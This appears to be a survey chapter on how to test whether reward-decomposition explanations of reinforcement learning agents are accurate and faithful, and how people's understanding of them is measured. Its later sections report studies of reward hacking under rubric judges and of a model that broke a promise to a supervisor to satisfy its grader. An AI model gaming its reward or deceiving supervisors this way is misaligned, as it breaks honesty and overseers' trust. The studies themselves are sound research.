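Juozapaitis and colleagues chose their Cliffworld grid because it is small enough to calculate the true values exactly. Its cells can hold cliffs, monsters, gold bars or treasure. The agent loses 10 points at a cliff, gains 10 for gold, and gains 1 or 15 for the two treasures. The game ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure. Under the best policy, the agent goes around a range of cliffs to the larger treasure and avoids the monster.

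The researchers trained agents with neural versions of drQ, decomposed SARSA and HRA, and averaged the learning curves over five runs. At successive points in training, they extracted the greedy policy, computed its exact component values and measured how far the agent's learned values deviated from them. The deviation fell almost to zero for drQ and decomposed SARSA, and both agents learned the best policy. HRA's deviation stayed large, and the agent failed at the task. Results were similar in a version of the grid where moves sometimes don't go as intended.

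HRA's values deviate from the true values because HRA predicted rewards that it never collected. The true values are computed for each agent's own policy, so an agent that played badly but predicted its results correctly would have a deviation of zero. The clearest case is the agent that got stuck against a wall just below the treasure. HRA's treasure value for moving into the wall is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, and gold ten steps away would add about 9 points. The total of about 24 is higher than the 15 for moving up, so the agent never leaves the wall and never collects either reward. The true value of moving into the wall is therefore 0 in both components. The treasure bar looks sensible by itself, but it is wrong by nearly 15 points.

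The result for decomposed SARSA is better than its learning rule would suggest. Its values describe a policy that makes 10% of its moves at random. With four directions to choose from, an agent following this policy along a cliff edge has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each step. That should add about −0.25 to the cliff bar for every step along the edge, when the true value for the greedy agent is 0. The most likely explanation is that such errors are small compared with HRA's and have little effect on an average over the whole grid. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that some SARSA explanations in their experiments violate intuition, but their case studies include no example.

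A small average deviation also does not show whether the errors would matter to a reader. In the swerving car's table, crash avoidance had an advantage of 6 and progress 5, against disadvantages of 4 for fuel and 3 for tyre wear. If the agent overstates the crash advantage by 1.5, crash avoidance alone outweighs the disadvantages and progress drops out of the MSX. Overstating the fuel disadvantage by 1.5 produces the same average deviation but leaves the components of the MSX unchanged.

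Cliffworld is also only weak evidence about deep networks. The input marked which cell the agent was in, and each component's network had no hidden layer, so each component in effect had a separate weight for every cell and action. This is close to a lookup table, for which the theorem already guarantees the correct values. The experiment confirms that drQ reaches accurate values in a reasonable amount of training and that HRA's error is large in practice. It does not show how well a network does in states it has rarely or never visited.

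### Lunar Lander

A lander's position, speed and angle vary continuously, so nobody can list every state and compute its true value. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined individual decisions instead. They split the reward into eight components: crashing, landing safely, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines, and four shaping rewards for angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed.

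The drQ and SARSA agents learned to land consistently. Just above the pad, they relied on shaping rewards, as they typically did in their other decisions, and the crash penalty had hardly any influence. The researchers consider this a problem because the designer ultimately cares about landing, not the shaping rewards that guide the agents toward it.

A small crash difference can be correct, though, because a competent agent can recover from most single mistakes. If firing the engine lowers the chance of a crash from 2% to 1%, the true crash difference is about 1 point, which a modest difference in the speed reward easily exceeds. The agent might still avoid crashes reliably. Rollouts of both actions from the same state would show whether the small difference was correct, but the researchers report none.

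The HRA agent got worse as training went on. It chose crashing over incurring penalties, and ended its flights by either leaving the frame or tipping over.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared a lander's component values with the rewards it later received. Their agent landed successfully, and most components matched well, except for the landing reward. At the end of a flight, its predicted value stayed flat while the true discounted reward kept rising. They found that the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward. The lander's inputs don't change during the wait, so the network could not determine from them how many steps were left.

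They then trained two new networks on 2,000 recorded flights to predict only the landing reward. One received the original inputs, and the other also received the time since the lander stopped moving. On the last 25 steps of 200 new successful landings, the extra input cut the typical error (the root mean squared error) from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation from 0.52 to almost 1.

A short calculation suggests that the missing input accounts for nearly all of the original error. With a reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value rises from about 79 to 100 over 25 steps. If a network receives the same input throughout, the best it can do is predict the average, about 89, which gives a typical error of 6.4. More training would not have helped much. But the evidence is narrow. It covers only flights that ended well and only the actions the agent took, and an RDX also needs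 the value of the action the agent did not take.

### The sign check

Rollouts require a simulator that the tester can restore to a chosen state. A much easier check requires only the reward function. A component that can only subtract points can never have a positive value, so a positive bar for it must be inaccurate about outcomes, whatever the agent's policy. The same is true of a negative bar for a component that can only add points.

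Juozapaitis and colleagues found such bars in their HRA lander, where some penalties had large positive values, and traced them to the Adam optimiser. HRA's learning rule probably made the problem worse. It uses each component's highest value among the next actions, and for a penalty the highest value is the one most likely to be wrongly positive. The researchers report no comparison with another optimiser, so how much Adam contributed is uncertain. They argue convincingly that nobody would have noticed the error in the total, because the total can be positive or negative.

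The fault isn't limited to HRA. The crash values that drifted around zero in MacGlashan and colleagues' lander came from a method in which all components share one policy. The drift was worst when the agent trained on a short memory of recent experience, 20,000 steps instead of a million. To correct it, they capped the training target at zero:

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\bigl(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\bigr)$$

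They also added a training penalty for any positive crash prediction.

The same reasoning also limits how large the values can be. A crash happens only once and subtracts 100 points, so a crash value of −130 is impossible, as is one of +5. A penalty of at most 1 point per step can't add up to more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

Passing the sign check is weak evidence that a value is accurate, because a crash value of −5 passes even if the true value is −60. The tester also has to know exactly how the reward works. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the speed component as one that only subtracts points, while MacGlashan and colleagues list only crashing and the two fuel costs as components that can never be positive. If a designer rewards the lander for slowing down instead of penalizing it for being fast, a positive speed value may be accurate. Correcting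 the sign may also hide an error without fixing its cause, since a crash value capped at zero can still be far from the truth.

### Predictions for each time step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* makes the most thorough comparison with exact values since Cliffworld. It trains a separate predictor for each kind of event, such as picking up a passenger or running out of fuel. Each predictor learns how many such events to expect within the next step, the next two steps, and so on up to 30. Subtracting each estimate from the next gives the probability that the event happens at a particular step, and multiplying this by the event's reward gives the expected reward at that step.

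The test environment is a taxi on a small grid. The taxi earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for the drop-off, and loses 1 point per move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. Every move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The taxi chooses its actions from an ordinary table of total values, without using the predictors. The predictions can therefore be accurate about outcomes, but they cannot be faithful to the taxi's computation.

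The researchers ran the taxi for 10,000 episodes, computed the exact probabilities for every state it reached, and compared them with the predictions for all actions, including those the taxi did not choose. They repeated this over ten runs. The table gives the errors in percentage points. The typical error is the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| Event | Typical error, chosen action | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen action | Largest error, other actions |
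|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |
| Pickup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 1.3 | 23 | 21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| Traffic | 1.6 | 1.6 | 28 | 48 |
| Moving | 2.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 78 |

The researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable for all actions. The averages support this, but the largest errors do not. An error of 34 percentage points in the probability of running out of fuel is worth 34 points of reward at that step, more than the 30 points the taxi earns for a completed trip. Such errors must be rare, and some may cancel over time if the predictor places the event a step too early or too late. Errors are mostly larger for actions the taxi did not choose, which are the ones a person asks about in a "why not" question.

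The predictors start at zero and learn upwards, and the researchers observed that they mostly underestimate the true values. Someone relying on the explanation would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of running out of fuel.

Where the predictions are accurate, they show details that component values hide. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi drives straight to the passenger, who gets in around step 4 or 5 and out around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it refuels first and doesn't reach the passenger until about step 18. This change of plan would barely alter the bar for the pickup component, because at a discount factor of 0.99 a pickup is worth 9.5 points at step 5 and 8.2 at step 20. The step-by-step chart also shows a possible fuel penalty at step 10 when the taxi starts with 10 units, since repeated traffic can strand the taxi. The researchers suggest that a designer could use this to adjust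 the penalty so that the taxi refuels in that case too.

Few other explanation methods have been tested this way. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, retrained Atari agents to predict their reward at each future step. They compared the sum of these predictions with the original agent's $Q$-values instead of with the rewards received. If those $Q$-values were wrong, a sum that matched them perfectly would be wrong too.

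### Accurate totals, inaccurate differences

An RDX is the difference between two values. When the values are large and the difference is small, the difference can be badly wrong even if both values are nearly right. Its error is at most the sum of the errors in the two values, so if deviations are near zero for every action, as in Cliffworld, the RDXs are accurate too. A high correlation between predictions and outcomes is not enough, as two tests from 2026 show, though both examined the total reward and not its components.

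Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model...*, tested the value network of an agent that controls a simulated building's ventilation. They applied each candidate action for five minutes, let the agent control the building for the rest of the day and added up the reward. Across 470 candidates in 30 states, the network's predictions correlated with these totals at 0.9995. But the network identified the best candidate in only 7 of the 30 states, compared with about two for random guessing. The correlation mostly reflects differences between states, because the choice of action within a state evidently affected the reward much less.

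Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, found the same weakness in a simulation where eight agents fight a fire together. The value networks explained 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's return. For single agents at saved moments, Moghaddasi then replayed each of the 20 possible actions to the end of the fire and measured how much better or worse it turned out than the agent's average. The networks' estimates of these differences were 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise test at earlier moments. Predicting no difference between actions would have been more accurate. Each network rated some actions above others even in cases where all 20 led to the same return in every replay, which made up 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, depending on the network.

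The training data is part of the reason. At each moment the network learns from the result of the one action the agent took. It gets no result for the other 19, so their values depend on what it has learned elsewhere. The same applies to component values, and for these an accurate total is even less reassuring, because errors in different components can cancel.

Measuring differences by rollout also takes a lot of computation. Moghaddasi used the same random events for all 20 actions so that a lucky change in the fire would not favour one of them. In a related test of one-step effects, using separate random events made the variance 934 times larger. Even with shared events, 16 replays per action left about as much noise as signal, and for one network 256 replays were too few to rank the actions reliably.

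## Testing faithfulness by changing a component or an input

Even when every bar is accurate, the chart doesn't show which component determined the choice. A tester can find out by removing a component or changing its weight. If that component determined the choice, the choice should change.

### Removing a component from the decision

Take a warehouse robot that chooses between a short, busy corridor and a longer, empty one. The numbers are invented.

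| Reward component | Busy corridor | Empty corridor | Empty minus busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Delivery time | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Collisions | −6 | −1 | +5 |
| Total | 43 | 44 | +1 |

The robot takes the empty corridor. The battery component has by far the tallest bar, but removing it leaves totals of 4 for the empty corridor and 3 for the busy one, so the robot still takes the empty corridor. Removing the collision component leaves totals of 45 for the empty corridor and 49 for the busy one, so the robot switches to the busy corridor. The collision component therefore decides the choice, although it has the shortest bar for the chosen action.

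Changing a weight gives a more gradual measure. Let $G$ be the chosen action's lead over the alternative and $\Delta_c$ its difference in component $c$. Multiplying that component by $w$ changes the lead to $G-(1-w)\Delta_c$, which reaches zero at

$$w=1-\frac{G}{\Delta_c}$$

The robot would switch corridors if collisions counted less than 0.8 times as much as they do now, or if delivery time counted more than 1.25 times as much. No change in how much the battery counts would make it switch.

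Removing one component at a time can miss the influence of components that back each other up. Suppose two components each favour the chosen action by 5 and a third opposes it by 3. If only one of the first two is removed, the action still leads by 2, so neither would seem to matter, even though removing both reverses the choice.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by adding the components in every possible order and averaging each one's effect. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates the method with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two form a majority, so all three have equal influence. The paper applies the method to the inputs an agent observes, but the method also works for reward components. If the score is 1 when the chosen action leads and 0 otherwise, the two advantages of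 5 each get half the credit. The disadvantage gets none, because removing it never changes the choice.

The removal test cannot fail for an agent that adds up its component values and picks the action with the highest total. The result follows from the RDX by arithmetic, so it adds no evidence of faithfulness. The test could fail only for an agent whose choice does not follow automatically from the displayed values.

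### Retraining without a component

People may also want to know how the agent would have behaved if it had been trained without a component. Removing the component from one decision does not show this, because the remaining bars still describe the policy trained with that component.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. In the left room it can take either a treasure worth 15 or gold worth 10, and in the right room it can take gold worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trained agent values going left at 13.5 in treasure and 0 in gold, because it would take the treasure, and going right at 5.4 in gold. It goes left. If the tester removes the treasure component from the decision, the agent goes right, since 5.4 is more than 0. If the tester instead retrains the agent without treasure, it learns to take the gold in the left room, which is worth 9 after discounting, and still goes left.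 Treasure therefore decided the trained agent's choice, even though an agent trained without treasure would make the same one.

Retraining is common in work on language models. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, then retrained it with each of five reward components set to zero in turn. Without the component for the quality of tool arguments, the model's score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark but rose on another. In *RSAT* (2026), models answered questions about tables and cited the cells that supported each answer. When the researchers left out the reward for well-supported citations, one model's score for citation support fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while its score for answer quality rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635.

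These experiments show convincingly what a component contributes to training. They are weaker evidence about why the original model gave a particular answer, because retraining produces a different model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* raises the same concern about agents retrained on fewer inputs. Such an agent solves a different problem, and it may have little in common with the original agent if the original learned imperfectly.

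### Agents that act through a separate policy network

In actor-critic methods, one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic values more highly. In use, the actor chooses without the critic, so deleting a component from the critic would not change behaviour. The critic's bars are therefore not strictly faithful to the computation that chooses actions, although they do show what shaped the actor.

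MacGlashan and colleagues developed a measure for such agents called influence. It applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. Ideally, the influence of component $c$ would be the distance between the best policy's action with the component and without it. That would require retraining, so they compare a single training step instead:

$$I_c(s)=\lambda\left\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg c}(s,a)\right\|$$

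Here $Q_{\neg c}$ is the total without component $c$, the gradient $\nabla_a$ gives the direction in which changing the action raises value fastest and how steeply it rises, and $\lambda$ is the step size. Since $Q_{\neg c}$ differs from $Q$ only by component $c$, the formula reduces to the steepness of that component's own value times the step size and the component's weight. A component like the robot's battery therefore has no influence.

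The shortcut detects that a component influences the action, but not how far the action would move without it. Suppose a car's throttle $a$ runs from 0 to 1, with a progress value of $-(a-1)^2$ and a safety value of $-4a^2$. The total is highest at $a=0.2$, where the slopes are +1.6 and −1.6, so the measure gives the two components equal influence. But the best throttle would be 1 without safety and 0 without progress, so removing safety moves the action four times as far as removing progress.

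MacGlashan and colleagues used a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course to test a diagnosis based on influence. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent expected almost no forward progress. They suspected that the penalty was teaching the walker to stand still, so they trained walkers with a penalty weight that started at 0.01 and rose to 1. Over ten trials, these walkers made significantly more progress early in training than walkers with a constant penalty.

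Because this prediction could have been wrong, it is better evidence than a plausible reading of a chart. But it is about the course of training, not a single decision, and an experienced designer might have guessed anyway that a heavy penalty for falling discourages walking.

No published test appears to have checked the critic's bars against an actor's individual decisions. One could train a copy of the actor for a few more steps against a critic with one component removed, then see whether the copy's action changes as the influence measure predicts. Calculating influence from the critic alone cannot show whether the actor follows the critic.

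*xSRL* (2024) comes closest to a fidelity score for such agents. Its explanations summarize an agent's behaviour as a graph and show a task value and a risk value separately. The researchers scored how well the graph reproduced the agent's actions and both values. When they attacked a soft actor-critic agent, the score for actions fell to 42.8%. Even perfect scores could leave it unclear whether the risk value affected the agent's actions.

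### Masking and disturbing the inputs

Most fidelity tests in explainable reinforcement learning change what the agent observes rather than the reward components. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers usually remove the inputs, states or data that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. They treat a larger drop in performance as higher fidelity.

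*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard set of such tests and compares seven methods that score how important each input is to an agent's action. The masking tests set inputs to zero and count how often the agent still chooses the same action. This should happen rarely when important inputs are masked and often when unimportant ones are. The noise tests add small random amounts to the inputs and measure how much the agent's output changes, which should be a lot for important inputs and little for unimportant ones. Each test's score combines results for different numbers of changed inputs.

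The two kinds of test can disagree completely. These are the Lunar Lander results for two of the seven methods:

| Test | Better score | TabularSHAP | TabularLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action, important inputs masked | Lower | 0.116 | 0.323 |
| Same action, unimportant inputs masked | Higher | 0.693 | 0.472 |
| Output change, noise in important inputs | Higher | 5.258 | 6.179 |
| Output change, noise in unimportant inputs | Lower | 4.895 | 3.755 |

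TabularSHAP ranks first of the seven methods on both masking tests and fifth on both noise tests. The ranks are reversed for TabularLIME. Xiong and colleagues, who invented TabularSHAP, blame its noise results on the test and write that perturbation "lacks a solid theoretical framework". That may be true, but masking, on which TabularSHAP ranks first, also alters the inputs. TabularSHAP analyses a set of decision trees trained to imitate the agent, instead of the agent's own network.

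The benchmark's stability test changes an input slightly and divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. On Lunar Lander, scores ranged from 2.6 for the most stable method to 6.4 for the least. Stability is more a convenience for users than a sign of faithfulness, because an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score. A faithful explanation may also have to change sharply near the point where an agent switches actions.

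A more basic objection is that altered inputs may be unlike any the agent was trained on. In Lunar Lander, zero is a real reading rather than a marker for "unknown". A horizontal position of zero puts the lander directly over the pad, and a height of zero puts it level with the pad. If the tester masks the height of a lander in mid-flight by setting it to zero, the network receives a combination of readings that is very unlikely to occur, and its response may have little to do with how it normally flies.

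*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) replaces masked inputs with their average values instead of zeros. It also cites earlier work showing that shuffling inputs can give a model kinds of inputs it was never trained on. Fidelity scores can easily confuse readers. This paper's formula gives a score of 1 when masking the top inputs changes nothing, but its text describes a score near 1 as a noticeable change.

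*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* rejects placeholder values because an agent has no reason to treat them as missing information. For a set $C$ of known inputs, it instead averages the agent's action probabilities over the states the agent actually visits in which those inputs have the same values:

$$\mu(s_C,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\right]$$

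This avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to an input the agent ignores if that input tends to vary with one the agent uses.

A small effect is also hard to interpret. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) examined models fitted to sequences of choices. Removing the record of past rewards may barely change such a model, even if rewards strongly affected the original choices, because the earlier choices also carry useful information. The same could happen with an agent whose inputs overlap.

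None of these results applies directly to reward bars. *XRL-Bench* treats reward decomposition as a separate family of methods and does not score it. No shared benchmark appears to include a fidelity or stability score for reward decomposition.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a different kind of test. They will give an AI coding agent a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and an explanation method, and measure how well the agent performs after the repair. Reward decomposition is first on their list of methods. In one planned fault, the reward for a large treasure is 1.5 instead of 10, so the agent stays near small treasures. The repair score is the fraction of lost performance that the coding agent restores:

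$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

They will compare each method with a coding agent that has no explanations. They expect some methods to do worse than this baseline because they draw attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They have not yet published results. A good score would show that an explanation was useful for debugging, but not necessarily that the bars were faithful, because a coding agent might find the fault in the source code either way.

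### What each component value depends on

A reward bar doesn't show which part of the state led the agent to expect that reward. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider this the main limitation of reward decomposition. In the Atari game Gopher, where a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, they mapped the pixels that most affected each component value. For the hole-filling component, the map highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward rather than causing it. The bar could still be faithful to the computation, but a reader would naturally assume that the estimate came from the hole.

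Such maps can also mislead. Lu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Atrey and colleagues of an agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player breaks through a wall of bricks. A map seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the wall. But the highlighting disappeared when the researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, which refuted that interpretation.

Lu and colleagues therefore train the agent's network to select a part of the state for each reward component, using three criteria:

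- **Sufficiency:** the selected part should contain everything needed to predict that reward and account for the action.
- **Sparseness:** it should contain as little else as possible.
- **Orthogonality:** the parts selected for different rewards should share as little information as possible.

The method has two versions. R-Mask selects the parts of the image that predict each reward. Q-Mask selects parts of the image while learning the component values, and the agent then chooses its actions using only those parts.

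Researchers tested R-Mask by giving the agent the masked image instead of the full one and counting how often it made the same decision. In Gopher, with all three criteria, the agent made the same decision 84.6% of the time, although the masks kept only about a tenth of the image information by the researchers' rough measure. Without the sparseness and orthogonality criteria, the masks kept about half the information and agreement was 79.9%. In Ms. Pac-Man, agreement was 65.8% with all three criteria. It rose to 88.2% without sparseness and orthogonality, but those masks kept 93% of the information, so they explained very little.

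The researchers note that the method works less well when rewards depend on each other, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating an energy pill lets the player eat ghosts. The objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies to the scores. The agent may change its decision because the mask removed something it relied on, or only because the masked image is unlike those it was trained on.

Q-Mask largely avoids this problem because its agent learns to act on masked images, but the masks can lower its performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Q-Mask agent scored 19.8, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask. In a small grid game where the researchers knew the true causes, Q-Mask identified them better than R-Mask did. The approach is promising for simple tasks, but the experiments tested only the masks, not the reward bars shown with them.

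### Per-criterion scores for language models

Developers of language models also divide rewards into parts. In a common form of training, a reward model scores complete responses, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Some reward models score several attributes separately. In other systems, an AI judge marks each criterion on a checklist, called a rubric, as met or not, and the system adds up the weighted marks.

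These scores are rewards for a finished response, not forecasts of future reward. If the total is their weighted sum, a chart of them is faithful to how the reward is calculated. But the language model doesn't do that calculation when it writes. As with a critic and its actor, the scores show what shaped the model, which may differ from what drives a particular response.

Per-component explanations may not even explain the reward well. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) objects that individual attribute scores remain opaque. For instance, a low helpfulness score doesn't show what was unhelpful. The paper's alternative breaks the reward model's internal activity into interpretable features, whose weights a developer can change to alter the reward model's judgement. These interventions don't show how the language model trained with that reward model makes its decisions.

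The judge can also be wrong about individual criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a weak judge and checked the judge's verdicts against those of three stronger models. In medicine, among the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A chart of the weak judge's marks would have been faithful to the training reward, but by the end of training most of the new marks would have been wrong.

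*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest evidence from an intervention. It edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a rubric reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The reward therefore gave higher scores to answers that mentioned many things, even if they left out the most important advice.

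Models trained on this reward wrote answers four times as long, and their rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But their score on doctor-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then kept the wording of every training criterion but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. Models trained this way recovered a third of the lost score. This is strong evidence that how criteria are combined affects what a model learns. It explains a tendency across many answers, but not why a model included a particular sentence in one of them.

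In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) infer that if a trained model produced a response, the reward model must have scored it highly. They then explain the response by looking for the training data that led to the high score. The inference is doubtful because the training they describe also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. A model may therefore produce a response with a modest reward because it was already likely to do so before training. The researchers improved unsatisfactory responses by removing the influence of the data they had identified and fine-tuning the model again. This result shows that the method can help repair responses, but it is less direct evidence that the method correctly explains the original ones.

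A trained model can earn high rewards without representing the reward at all, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, so it takes experiments to find out whether a model pursues what its grader rewards. They tested this by changing what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

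The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please each time.

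These results suggest that the grader's preferences became a larger part of the model's reasons for acting as training went on. A list of what the grader rewards could explain the late version's behaviour on such tasks fairly well, if the model's beliefs about the grader are correct. The evidence is limited to coding tasks and to broad preferences such as honesty or a style of code. Checking a per-criterion explanation of a single response would require changing the model's beliefs about one rubric criterion at a time, and no published test appears to have done this.

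## How people's understanding of an explanation is measured

Only an experiment with people can show how often they misread a chart. Such experiments study participants' mental models, the internal pictures of how the agent works that let them describe the agent and predict its behavior. Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from two kinds of evidence. Objective measures are scores for answers that can be right or wrong, such as a prediction of the agent's next action. Self-report measures are participants' ratings of their confidence, satisfaction, understanding or effort.

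### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most researchers who propose an explanation method never test it on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 mentioned some form of human testing in the title or abstract, and only 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had carried it out.

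That figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so the search would miss a paper whose abstract used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which tested with users, and a review of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, eight of which did. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite another count for reinforcement learning of 16 out of 74, which is close to Saulières's 55 out of 238. For this field, a share between a fifth and a third is more believable than 1%.

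Many of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### Questions with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it changes what people can do, and should choose a measure that suits the explanation's purpose and audience. They distinguish between debugging an agent and working with one, and for debugging they propose four prediction tasks, the first four in the table. Experiments on reward bars have also used the other two. The example questions are about the swerving car.

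| Task | Example question | What the explanation must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the car do now? | The total value of each action in this situation |
| Goal | Did its designers reward winning, saving fuel or staying on the track? | The reward function |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next few seconds? | A label for the current manoeuvre |
| Counterfactual | Would it still swerve if the obstacle were further away? | The values for the altered situation |
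| Priorities | Which affects its choices more, progress or fuel? | A ranked list of components |
| Free description | How does it choose its actions? | A summary of the decision rule |

Asking people to predict an agent's next action is easy to score and works in almost any environment. But people can often guess a sensible agent's next action from common sense, and one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. Asking for the next several actions, or for the action the agent rates lowest, makes guessing harder. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, researchers have to offer a short list, and the difficulty of the question depends largely on which wrong answers they include.

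To test goal identification, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions. They then show participants an explanation of one agent's decisions and ask which goal that agent was trained for. The researchers know the correct answer because they wrote the reward functions, but participants may be able to guess it from a superficial clue. In Towers and colleagues' version, only one of the four goals involved negative rewards, so a participant who saw a minus sign could identify that goal without understanding anything else.

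In long tasks, sub-goals are more informative than the next action, which is too small a unit, or the final goal, which is too large. But researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal. Gyevnar and Towers use the example of a soldier who guards a farmer against skeletons. When the soldier heads for a bridge, one researcher might label the sub-goal "cross the bridge" and another "protect the farmer", so a participant could lose a point for choosing a different description from the researcher's.

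A counterfactual question asks what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. This is a more demanding test of whether someone knows why the agent acted as it did. Checking whether a participant's answer is the best one takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the smallest change that would alter the action. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by editing the input themselves and asking participants to predict the new output.

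In ranking tasks, participants judge which reward component the agent puts first. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented components in pairs and let participants choose either one or answer that the agent was indifferent. They suggest that reward bars may have suited this question so well that other kinds of explanation had little left to add.

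The correct ranking of an agent's priorities can also be unclear. One of Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man agents earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. But it concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze is full of them, and the researchers counted those as its top priority. A participant who answered "ghosts" would have been marked wrong, even though each ghost earned the largest reward.

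Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had people watch an agent make 14 decisions and then write a description of its method in their own words. Answers earned 25% of the mark for each of four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximizing its score, plus a little for finer points and minus a little for errors. To check the marking, two researchers independently labelled a fifth of the answers using 18 codes. Their agreement was above 80% on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that both assigned by the number that at least one assigned. One of them then marked the rest.

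An open question can reveal misunderstandings that the researchers never thought to ask about. It also favours people who write well or have picked up the right vocabulary. Someone who has looked at 14 charts of summed rewards can write that the agent maximizes its total reward without being able to predict any of its moves. High agreement between markers doesn't solve this problem, because both may give credit for the same empty phrase.

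Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, recommend measuring understanding with more than one task. They cite research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. They also recommend asking participants for a reason and a confidence rating with every prediction, since the reason can distinguish understanding from a lucky guess. Explaining a system improves people's understanding of it, so it is best to ask participants for a written description after they have made their predictions.

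### Time and teamwork

Researchers can record how long each answer takes without asking participants anything extra. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using this time as a rough measure of mental effort but warn that it is very noisy. A slow answer may mean the chart was confusing or the person studied it carefully, and a fast one may mean the chart was clear or the person ignored it. Time limits also make the figures harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues allowed 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one, so their averages understate how long the slowest participants would have taken without a limit.

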